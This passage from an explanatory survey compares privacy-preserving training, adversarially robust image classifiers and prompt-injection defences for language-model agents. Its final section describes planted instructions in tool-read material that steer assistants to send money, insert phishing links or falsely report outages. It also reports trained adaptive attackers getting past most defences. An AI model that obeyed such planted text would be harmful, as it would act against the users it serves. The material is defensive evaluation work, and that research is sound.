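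Mokhtari and colleagues tested private training on CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays, and EyePACS, which has 35,126 training photos of retinas for grading diabetic eye disease. They measured AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For a single disease, this is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 50%.

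The table gives the highest AUC among the models in their main comparison. The published results in the last column come from other researchers.

| Dataset and other data used | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy | Best published, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS, none | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.7% | – |
| EyePACS, public images | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| CheXpert, none | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 87.3% | – |
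| CheXpert, public images | 80.6% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 87.6% | 93.7% |

On EyePACS, a dataset of retinal photos, public images helped a lot at ε = 3 and ε = 8. At ε = 1, the best model was 14 percentage points below the best model trained without privacy. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by only 2 points between ε = 8 and ε = 1 for models first trained on ImageNet, so that result was a poor guide to retinal photos. On CheXpert, public images added only about 2 or 3 points at any ε.

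Comparing a private model with the wrong baseline can make privacy seem to reduce performance very little. The best model for CheXpert at ε = 1 without public images, which uses hand-designed features, scored 78.2%. The same model scored 80.7% without privacy, an apparent loss of 2.5 points. But a hospital that didn't need privacy could have trained a better network and scored 87.3%, so the actual loss was about 9 points.

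The five changes that helped so much on CIFAR-10 had uneven effects on EyePACS and CheXpert. At ε = 3, normalisation, a version of the first change, raised one EyePACS model that used hand-designed features from 57.1% to 66.4%. The other four changes together added only 0.3 points. Using altered copies of each photo generally lowered the results on EyePACS. On CheXpert, the full set of changes raised the corresponding model from 79.2% to 82.2%, about level with the best models that used public images.

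Mokhtari and colleagues trained every model for 20 passes through the data. Larger batches therefore meant fewer training steps, which may explain why they did not help on the smaller EyePACS dataset.

Private training can do better than these models. Other researchers had already reached 86.3% on CheXpert at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8 after training on a larger version of ImageNet. The better result is still 4.5 points below the best published result without privacy. A strong guarantee therefore reduces accuracy much less than early results suggested, but for medical images the loss is still large enough to affect diagnoses.

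### A lower limit on the noise

Better training can't remove the noise altogether. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves a limit for a single pass through data randomly divided into M batches.

Their measure of leakage, κ, is the greatest distance between the trade-off function (the lowest possible rate of missed members at each FPR) and the straight line for random guessing, so κ = 0 means perfect privacy. The largest possible value is about 0.71. They prove that DP-SGD must satisfy at least one of

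σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

With 1,000 batches, either the noise level σ is at least 0.27 or the leakage measure κ is at least 0.32. If κ is 0.32, an attacker can miss only about 28% of members while wrongly flagging about 28% of non-members. Splitting the data into a million batches lowers the minimum σ only to 0.19, so a developer can't avoid this limit by taking many more, smaller steps. In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, noise at this level already reduced accuracy substantially.

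The limit is fairly mild because many researchers accept an ε of 8, and with 1,000 batches, a σ below 0.27 only forces ε to be at least about 1. For realistic training with several passes, privacy accounting already gives an ε well above 10 at such low noise. The theorem adds a simple formula for a limit that better accounting cannot remove.

It also assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update during training. Ertan and van Dijk stress that the limit comes from this assumption and not from DP-SGD itself.

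That explains how the theorem can be true even though DP-SGD did so well in the canary tests. The medium setting in those tests used σ = 0.2 and about 24 batches per pass, which puts σ below the limit of about 0.4 for that number of batches. (The limit may differ by a constant factor if the batches were drawn differently.) An attacker who saw every update could therefore do much better than guessing in the worst case. The attacker in the canary tests saw only the finished model and identified 2.7% of the canaries.

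### How far apart the proof and the tests are

By the audit formula, the medium setting's TPR of 2.7% at an FPR of 0.1% gives a lower limit on ε of ln 27, or about 3.3, before any correction for chance. The proven upper limit was about 3,600. For the high setting, the lower limit is about 4.6 and the proven upper limit is about 180 million.

We can infer little about the true ε from most of that gap. At an FPR of 0.1%, this formula would give only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, even for an attack that identified every canary. The test therefore couldn't have distinguished an ε of 10 from one of 180 million. The result is useful because it shows that one strong attack exposed few canaries, but it doesn't show that the true ε is anywhere near 5.

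Where auditors can measure ε more closely, the gap shrinks to about 30%, as Modi and colleagues report for earlier audits. In some of these settings, the attacker could directly choose the gradient of a planted record. In others, the attacker could only plant an image and inspect the finished model, which is closer to what a real attacker could do.

Modi and colleagues' filter brought the audited ε close to zero with negligible loss of accuracy. It scores how unusual each record looks to the current model and leaves out the most unusual ones. A record's score can depend on other records only through the privately trained model, so the researchers can prove that two datasets that differ in one record still differ in only one after filtering, and the original privacy guarantee still holds. Most heuristic defences don't allow such a proof, because they change the training in ways that depend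 on the whole dataset.

Some unusual records may belong to people from small minority groups, so leaving these records out could make the model work less well for those groups. Modi and colleagues found this effect mild when the group was large enough or the filter removed few records. They warn that the audited ε is not a formal guarantee, because future attacks may raise it. The experience with HAMP, SELENA and distillation is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

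A company can make the weaker attacker more realistic by calculating all the gradients itself and publishing only the finished model. Tests against the finished model are then a fair guide to what today's attackers could do. If the company later releases intermediate versions, those tests no longer cover everything attackers can see, but DP-SGD's proven ε still applies because its accounting assumes that every intermediate version is public.

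## Robust image classifiers: what measurement showed about accuracy

Robust image classifiers turned out to be less accurate on ordinary photos than undefended ones, though many researchers had expected them to be at least as accurate. Some researchers then concluded that the loss was unavoidable, but nobody has proved that for real photos. Papers on robust classifiers often leave out the accuracy of an undefended classifier, which makes the loss easy to underestimate.

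### Training on attacked photos

Adversarial training trains a classifier on photos that an attack has already altered. It tries to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over every δ in S ],

where the average covers the training photos x and their labels y. As before, θ is the classifier's internal settings, L is the loss and S is the set of alterations the threat model allows. The maximisation inside the brackets is an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), and the minimisation outside is ordinary training.

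The program takes a batch of photos, searches for the most damaging alteration of each one, and adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered photos. It has to repeat the search for every batch because each adjustment changes the classifier's weaknesses. With ten PGD steps, each batch needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training with full training sets generally lowered accuracy, and that a larger limit on how much each image could be altered usually meant a larger loss. With small training sets, it sometimes raised accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. Many people had good reason to expect adversarial training to improve accuracy. Developers routinely add flipped or shifted copies of photos to the training data because the extra variety helps a classifier label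 new photos. Adversarial training looks like an extreme version of this, in which the program picks the most confusing copy each time.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The undefended classifier was 92.2% accurate on ordinary photos.

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Undefended classifier's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
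| 2 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

These rows don't form a trade-off curve, because the attacker's limit differs in each. Tsipras and colleagues also tried leaving half of each batch unaltered. At a limit of 8, this raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%.

### A task in which the conflict is unavoidable

To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues invented a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features, which are just numbers:

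x_1 = y with probability p, and −y otherwise;

x_2, …, x_{d+1} each come from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

The first feature is fairly reliable, giving the right label 95% of the time if p is 0.95. The others are weak because η is small. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the right side of zero, and the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

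Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. The attacker subtracts 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, and their average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The reliable feature is safe because the attacker would have to move it from +1 to −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this problem. Against an attacker who can change each feature by at least 2η,

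robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · (1 − clean accuracy).

When p = 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19 × 1% = 19%.

The reason lies in the inputs on which the reliable feature and the weak features disagree. Without an attack, these are the 5% of inputs on which the reliable feature is wrong, so the classifier should follow the weak features. A classifier that is 99% accurate is wrong on only 1% of inputs, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements.

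The attack reverses the weak features, so they now disagree with the reliable feature in the 95% of cases in which it is right. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the earlier disagreements, so it still follows the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time. A fifth of 95% is 19%. (In the remaining 5% of cases, every feature points to the wrong label.)

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%, and this limit falls towards zero as clean accuracy approaches 100%. More training data wouldn't raise the limit, because the theorem also applies to a classifier designed with complete knowledge of the task.

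### A setting that trades accuracy for robustness

If accuracy and robustness conflict, a developer needs a way to choose between them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, provide one with a training method called TRADES. They start by splitting a classifier's robust error, the share of photos it gets wrong under attack, into two parts:

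robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of photos the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but could get wrong after an allowed alteration, because those photos lie close to the boundary between two labels. Boundary error therefore equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, and dividing it by clean accuracy gives the attack success rate.

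TRADES minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the classifier's output for the original photo and f(x′) its output for an altered version within the limit. The first term rewards the right label on the original photo. The second rewards giving the same answer to the original and the altered photo, even if that answer is wrong. The weight β is the strength setting, which the paper writes as 1/λ.

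Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β, six of which appear in the table. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 58% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 49% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 43% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 41% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 38% |

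This is a trade-off curve because only β changes, while the network, data, attack and limit stay the same. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 gains more than 6 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 3 to 5 gains less than half a point for each point lost, so few developers would have reason to raise it that far. On MNIST digits, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points over the whole range of β.

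A better training method can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. On the larger network that Mądry and colleagues used, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.6% clean and 48.9% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for their version of adversarial training. On these figures, some of the earlier loss in accuracy came from the training method.

A weaker attack could have hidden the trade-off. On the larger network, PGD left the classifier 49.1% accurate with β = 1 and 56.6% accurate with β = 6. An older attack barely damaged either classifier, leaving them 84.0% and 81.2% accurate. An evaluator who had used only the older attack would have concluded that the looser setting, β = 1, was better for both accuracy and robustness.

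Zhang and colleagues also give an example of why the two goals might conflict. Suppose every input is a point on a line divided into short strips with alternating labels, each as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. A classifier that labels every point correctly makes no mistakes without an attack, but an attacker can push any point into the next strip, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that labels everything "positive" is right half the time, whatever the attacker does. The conflict arises because the two classes touch, so it matters whether classes of real photos touch too.

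### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this in four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, was a co-author. For each training image, they found the most similar image with a different label. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any single pixel, because the usual threat model limits the change to each pixel.

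| Dataset | Attacker's limit | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Brightness here runs from 0 to 1, so the attacker's limit of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 is the usual 8 out of 255, and the smallest distance is about 54 out of 255. The researchers removed a handful of duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. After that, the smallest distance was at least three times the attacker's limit in every dataset.

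That separation is more than enough for a robust and accurate classifier to exist. If different classes are always at least 2r apart and the attacker can change each pixel by less than r, an altered cat photo is less than r from the original and more than r from every real photo of anything else. A classifier that chooses the class of the nearest real photo would therefore be right every time, with or without an attack.

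However, this classifier would have to know every photo that could ever belong to each class, including photos nobody has taken yet. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only a sample of possible photos. They expect any very similar photos from different classes to be too rare to matter on these test sets.

The distances are also weak evidence of how hard such a classifier is to learn. Two different photos nearly always differ a lot at some pixel, whatever they show. If someone shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels at random, most of the photos would probably still be far from any photo with a different label, but no classifier could learn to predict the labels of new ones. Even the near-duplicates with different labels that Aerni and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 can be far apart by this measure, because shifting an edge slightly changes some pixels completely.

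Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. They point out that Tsipras and colleagues' task does not meet the separation condition, because its reliable feature is sometimes wrong and its bell curves overlap. The theorem also assumes an attacker who can move the weak features far enough to imitate the opposite class, whereas the usual limits on changes to photos are much smaller than the distances between classes.

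The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Tsipras and colleagues wrote that the conflict between accuracy and robustness *may* be unavoidable. They allowed that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier might exist for a given set of photos, but argued that ordinary networks could get some of their accuracy from fragile features. Robust training would stop a network from using those features, making it less accurate unless it learned better ones. A conflict is certain for one invented task, and trained networks have usually shown one on real photos, but neither result proves that it is unavoidable for real photos.

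### Robustness that doesn't carry over to new photos

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of the loss of accuracy by comparing results on training photos and new photos. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of its training photos correctly, and 93.5% under PGD attack. On new photos, those figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network could therefore be both accurate and robust on its training photos, but much of what it had learned didn't carry over to new ones. An undefended network's clean accuracy fell far less, from 100% on training photos to 93.8% on new ones.

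Dropout, a standard remedy for this problem, switches off random parts of a network during training so that it can't rely too much on any one part. With TRADES at β = 3, adding dropout raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 86.4% and robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%. On house numbers, TRADES with dropout reached 94.1% clean and 62.4% robust accuracy, while the best undefended network had 96.7% clean accuracy. But dropout slightly lowered the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Every robust network on that dataset also had clean accuracy at least 7 points below the undefended network's.

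Clean accuracy fell much less on the animal photos, from 93.5% without a defence to 92.3% with TRADES at β = 1, while robust accuracy rose from 7.9% to 79.9%. But these attacks were much easier to resist, because they could change each pixel by only about 1 level out of 255. All of these tests used ten PGD steps, and a stronger attack would probably lower the robust figures.

If robustness doesn't carry over to new photos, training on more photos is an obvious thing to try. The extra photos don't need human labels. The second term of the TRADES loss compares a classifier's answers for two versions of the same photo, so it never uses the correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a method called robust self-training, which also supplies labels for the first term:

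1. Train an ordinary, undefended classifier on the labelled photos.
2. Use it to label a large set of extra photos.
3. Train a robust classifier on both sets, with a penalty for changing its answer under attack.

The undefended classifier is vulnerable to attack but accurate on ordinary photos, so most of its labels are correct. Training the robust classifier on these labels makes it more likely to give the same correct answers.

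Other researchers generate artificial photos for the same purpose. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models on the public RobustBench leaderboard use extra data. Those models also differ from the rest in their networks and training methods, so we can't tell from their scores how much the data contributed. Yang and colleagues tested robust self-training only without extra photos. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of ordinary adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was lower.

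### Combining two classifiers

A developer can also combine the outputs of an accurate classifier and a robust one. *MixedNUTS* (2024) takes a weighted average of the probabilities from two existing classifiers, without training either one further.

This works if the robust classifier is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose it has a weight of 60% in the average, and an attacked cat photo makes the accurate classifier give "dog" a probability of 100%. If the robust classifier gives "cat" a probability of 90%, the average for "cat" is 60% × 90% = 54%, and the combined answer is right. If it gives "cat" only 60%, the average is 36% and the attack succeeds. On an ordinary cat photo, the robust classifier might wrongly give "dog" 55% and "cat" 45%. If the accurate classifier gives "cat" 100%, the average for "cat" rises to 67%, which corrects the mistake.

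MixedNUTS makes a correct prediction more likely by adjusting the robust classifier's confidence, which barely affects that classifier's own accuracy. It sets the adjustment and the mixing weight by searching over a fixed set of values.

The table compares MixedNUTS with the most robust RobustBench model for each dataset, as listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). CIFAR-100 has small photos like those in CIFAR-10, but sorted into 100 categories.

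| Dataset | MixedNUTS, clean | MixedNUTS, robust | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 69.7% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.1% | 41.8% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 58.5% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Neither classifier dominates the other on any of the three datasets. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 8 points of clean accuracy and loses 3 points of robust accuracy, which many developers would accept. On CIFAR-10, it gains less than 2 points of clean accuracy and loses more than 5 points of robust accuracy.

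The combination needs two networks, with about 500 million parameters in total for CIFAR-10. The more accurate network was also trained on a large outside dataset, so some of the combination's clean accuracy comes from extra data. Because combining classifiers is an unusual design, a fixed suite of attacks like AutoAttack may overestimate its robustness, and testing it with an attack built specifically for it would give better evidence.

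### The missing baseline

Papers on robust classifiers typically report clean accuracy and robust accuracy, then compare them with those of earlier robust classifiers. Bunzel argues that such papers rarely say how accurate an undefended classifier would have been, though he gives no count of those that leave this out. The TRADES paper partly fits his description. Its main comparison lists a clean accuracy of 84.9% for the stricter setting. The same network scored 95.3% with ordinary training, 10.4 points higher, but the paper reports the 95.3% only when describing a later experiment.

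VanillaBench calculates this loss for all 186 robust models that RobustBench listed across four sets of tests. Bunzel compares each model with several baselines, including the best published undefended classifier and an undefended one with the same or a similar network. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

| Dataset and attacker's limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against best undefended | Loss against matched network | Loss, exact matches only |
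|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 overall | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

(The "overall" limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness from 0 to 1, and allows a weaker attack.)

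Comparing a robust classifier with a matched network shows roughly how much accuracy is lost through robust training. The best undefended classifier is a useful baseline for a company that could otherwise have used it, but part of the difference in accuracy comes from larger networks and more data. Bunzel tried to exclude undefended classifiers that had used extra data, but the best score did not change on any dataset. He concedes that the labels he used to identify them may be imperfect.

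The matched figures are approximate too. Only 90 of the 184 matches are exact, and the other 94 use a related network because nobody had published an undefended score for the right one. The CIFAR-100 average also seems to contain a mistake. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which is 75.1% accurate, 20.2 points below its matched baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.3%, the same figure he gives for the substitute network on CIFAR-10, whereas a typical matched baseline for CIFAR-100 is 80.8%. The 14.0-point loss from exact matches is therefore more reliable than the 17.5-point average, although it covers only 10 models.

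Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables. One says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.5%.

Even with these problems, the overall result is fairly solid. The average loss is substantial with every baseline, and the exact matches for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give a loss of about 8 points. Two individual models exceeded their matched baselines, by about 0.4 points each. In all three tests with a per-pixel limit, combinations of two classifiers had the smallest losses against the best undefended classifier. Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest loss on CIFAR-10, but the figure matches an earlier method that combines the classifiers with an extra trained network. The ImageNet figure does match MixedNUTS.

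Bunzel writes that Tsipras and colleagues showed that the trade-off is inherent, which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. VanillaBench doesn't show this either, because it measures what particular methods achieved, and a better method could reduce the loss of accuracy.

### Whether the loss is shrinking

Robust models have become more accurate, though not steadily. On ImageNet, their average clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The best undefended classifier improved more slowly, from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap between the two narrowed from 25 points to under 14. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from about 12 points in 2019 to 6 in 2023, then rose to 8 in 2024. Each year's average covers a different set of models, so small changes mean little.

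*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) allows a closer comparison because it tests ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench on the same 1,000 photos. Two of the classifiers use the same type and size of network, Swin-B, but come from different research groups.

| Swin-B version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 75.3% | 38.8% |
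| 2024 | 79.1% | 53.1% |

The 2024 version dominates the older one, and its gain in robustness is far larger than chance could explain. Much of the 2022 model's weakness therefore came from how its developers trained it, not from the network or a fixed conflict between accuracy and robustness.

In the same tests, classifiers with higher robust accuracy also tended to have higher clean accuracy, because better networks and training improve both. A chart of many different robust models can therefore hide the trade-off between them. The trade-off appears when a developer adjusts one method, as with β in TRADES, or compares a robust model with an undefended version of the same network.

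These tests also show roughly how much PGD overstates robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD. The TRADES results and those of Yang and colleagues all come from PGD, so they are probably a few points too high.

According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so these comparisons may miss more recent progress. The three datasets are also old and carefully curated, and the loss of accuracy on other kinds of photos could be quite different.

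### When the loss is worth accepting

In their break-even calculation, Raff and colleagues assumed that a robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. TRADES classifiers are much less accurate under attack, so attacks have to be more common than they calculated before such a classifier is worth using.

Let A be the undefended classifier's clean accuracy, C the robust classifier's clean accuracy and R its robust accuracy. If every attack still beats the undefended classifier, and a successful attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the two classifiers do equal harm when the number of attacks per ordinary photo is

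(A − C) / (k · R).

On the larger network, the standard classifier's accuracy on ordinary photos (A) is 95.3%. TRADES with β = 1 has an accuracy of 88.6% on ordinary photos (C) and 49.1% under attack (R). If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust classifier is worth using only if there is more than about one attack for every 7 ordinary photos. Very few systems face that many. If a successful attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about one attack for every 740 ordinary photos.

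The stricter setting, β = 6, loses another 3.7 points of clean accuracy and gains 7.5 points of robust accuracy. At the same 100-to-1 ratio, it is the better choice only if there is more than one attack per 200 ordinary photos. Between those two rates, β = 1 does the least harm of the three. A company that expected one attack in 10,000 photos would do better with the undefended classifier, unless it thought a successful attack was more than about 1,350 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake.

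## Language-model defences: what the curves show now

On some tests, a defended language model is now both more secure and more useful than the undefended version, contrary to the common belief that security always makes an assistant less useful. But those tests used attacks fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt still break most of these defences. The same defended models also do much worse on some other kinds of work.

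### Three numbers from AgentDojo

AgentDojo pairs a user's request, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account. The tester runs the assistant on the request alone, then again with the attacker's instruction planted in material the assistant reads through its tools. One program checks whether the assistant finished the user's task. Another checks the simulated inbox or bank account to see whether the attacker's goal was met, so an assistant that only mentions the planted instruction doesn't count as hijacked.

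This gives three numbers: task completion without an attack, task completion under attack, and attack success. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) report all three in *Heads of Security* for Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign and with their own defence. Their defence, also called Heads of Security, changes how much weight the model gives to untrusted text.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Completion, no attack | Completion under attack | Attack success |
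|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.7% | 36.2% | 23.1% |
| SecAlign | 67.0% | 63.9% | 2.1% |
| Heads of Security | 58.5% | 52.4% | 0.9% |

Because a run can count in both of the last two columns, the undefended model could have finished between 13.1% and 36.2% of the attacked tasks without obeying the attacker. The range is 51.5% to 52.4% with Heads of Security and 61.8% to 63.9% with SecAlign. Both defences therefore dominate the undefended model on this test, whichever measure of utility the evaluator chooses.

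Testers who don't measure utility under attack can miss a serious fault in a defence. In Russinovich's tests on gpt-oss-20b, the filter PromptGuard-2 did not reduce utility on ordinary tasks. Under attack, however, utility was 31% with the filter and 55% without it, because the filter deleted the whole poisoned message, including the data the user needed.

AgentDojo figures from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different test sets, models and settings. Shilov and colleagues used 921 pairs of user task and attack for their main curves, while Russinovich used a fixed set of 180.

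### A trained attacker against seven defences

*PISmith* tested seven defences on 13 sets of tasks outside AgentDojo, covering question answering, document search, summarising and code completion. The planted instructions told the model to add a phishing link, praise a product, or falsely say that the user's subscription had expired or the service was down. The attacking model was trained on 100 examples, using 15,000 queries to its target, then got up to ten attempts at each test case.

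The table gives averages over the 13 sets, with the small model Qwen3-4B as the target. The fixed attack combines several well-known tricks.

| Defence | Utility | Fixed attack | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Repeat the user's request | 74% | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| Warn the model about planted text | 73% | 83% | 92% | 99% |
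| PromptArmor (removes suspicious text) | 74% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 72% | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 66% | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| DataFilter (removes suspicious text) | 63% | 22% | 49% | 71% |
| DataSentinel (filter) | 55% | 12% | 52% | 63% |

No defence comes close to the lower right of the chart. Against a single attempt, PromptGuard does worse than random refusal. It leaves 66% utility and 89% attack success, while refusing about 11% of requests at random would leave the same utility but cut attack success to about 82%. With ten attempts, PromptGuard does slightly better than random refusal, because an attacker could nearly always get past random refusal by trying again.

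The number of attempts also changes how the two strictest defences compare. DataFilter dominates DataSentinel with one attempt, but with ten, DataSentinel has the lower attack success, so neither dominates.

DataFilter lowers utility by only 11 points on average, but the loss varies widely between tasks. Utility stayed at 98% or more on the four question-answering sets, but fell from 100% to 34% on finding a passage in a long document and from 61% to 21% on completing code. A company that wanted a coding assistant would find DataFilter close to useless.

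These results are single points, not curves. The target was also a small model, and another language model judged whether each attack had worked. *PISmith* concludes that current defences can't combine utility with resistance to adaptive attacks. That conclusion is therefore broader than this evidence, although it fits what Nasr and colleagues found with other attacks and larger models.

The paper's AgentDojo results against GPT-5-nano show how much an attack success rate depends on the attacker's preparation. The best of AgentDojo's six fixed templates succeeded 2% of the time. An attacker trained on office tasks succeeded 24% of the time with one attempt. Adding practice tasks from AgentDyn, a harder benchmark built on AgentDojo, raised this to 52%, and allowing ten attempts raised it to 75%.

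### Heads of Security: real curves, but fixed attacks

A language model contains many units called attention heads, each of which decides how much every earlier piece of text should influence what comes next. Llama 3.3 70B has 5,120 of them. Heads of Security labels each piece of text as trusted, untrusted or part of the conversation's formatting, and learns separate multipliers for each head. A head's weight on a piece of text is then proportional to

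σ(g) · e^s,

where s is the head's ordinary score for that text and σ(g) is a learned multiplier between 0 and 1. A head that helps the model follow instructions can learn to disregard a web page, while a head that copies facts can go on reading it. The method trains only 46,080 numbers on this model, compared with 349 million for SecAlign.

Shilov and colleagues drew curves for gpt-oss-20b by training each defence at several learning rates, which control how far training changes the model. They plotted attack success against completion under attack. Heads of Security's curve dominated SecAlign's on AgentDojo and on WASP, a test of web-browsing assistants, and roughly matched it on two other benchmarks. Both defences dominated the undefended model. A third defence, ASIDE, left the model unable to use its tools, so utility was close to zero.

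The attacks behind these curves were static. Plotting utility under attack also makes the defences look slightly better than they are, because an undefended model loses utility whenever a planted instruction distracts it. The earlier Llama results are better evidence against the belief that security always reduces utility, because both defences also improved completion when there was no attack. SecAlign's designers had noticed the same side effect, which they hadn't expected.

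The researchers also tested a cruder version with a single parameter that reduces attention to untrusted text equally in every head. The results show where utility collapses. The last row gives the learned version at a comparable training setting for each benchmark.

| Weight on untrusted text, relative to normal | AgentDojo: completion under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: completion under attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
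|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| 9.5% | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| 3.6% | 22.6% | Under 0.4% | 2.7% | Under 0.4% |
| Learned for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% | 45.9% | 3.9% |

On AgentDojo, lowering the setting from 24% to 9.5% reduces utility by 10 points and attack success by almost 10. The next step reduces utility by another 28 points but attack success by only about one more. On AgentDyn, the assistant finishes almost nothing at that setting. The learned version avoids most of this loss, so much of the apparent conflict between security and utility came from a crude method.

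### What adaptive attacks did to it

Shilov and colleagues ran adaptive attacks separately, at one setting of each defence. They used InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark in which an attack succeeds if the assistant's first action uses the attacker's tool. One attack, RL-Hammer, trains a language model to write malicious instructions, learning only from the target's responses. The other has full access to the defended model and searches for text to add to the planted instruction. An AI system had spent 50 rounds improving this attack specifically against Heads of Security.

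| gpt-oss-20b on InjecAgent | Fixed attack | Best trained attacker | Full access, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 97% | 95% |
| SecAlign | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Heads of Security | 0% | 10% | 90% |

All three versions look perfect against the fixed attack, even the one with no defence. The trained attacker reveals clear differences between them. On Llama 3.3 70B, its highest success rates were 99%, 82% and 1%.

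The 10% success rate against Heads of Security is probably too low. It came from an attacker trained against SecAlign, while the one trained against Heads of Security reached only 2.6%. Training against the actual target should work at least as well, so the second attacker's training probably failed. Only about 3% of its training attempts succeeded, which left it little to learn from. *PISmith* was designed for training in which successes are this rare. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of SecAlign, it averaged 87% with one attempt, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer, so it would be an obvious method to try on Heads of Security.

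The defence mainly slows down an attacker with full access. Reaching 50% success took roughly three times as much computation as against the undefended model or SecAlign. The attacks used at most 10^17 arithmetic operations per case, which one modern graphics processor running at full speed could do in a few minutes. By the standard Nasr and colleagues borrow from cryptography, the defence isn't secure. The results without inside access are more relevant to a company that keeps its model private.

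### Costs that AgentDojo doesn't measure

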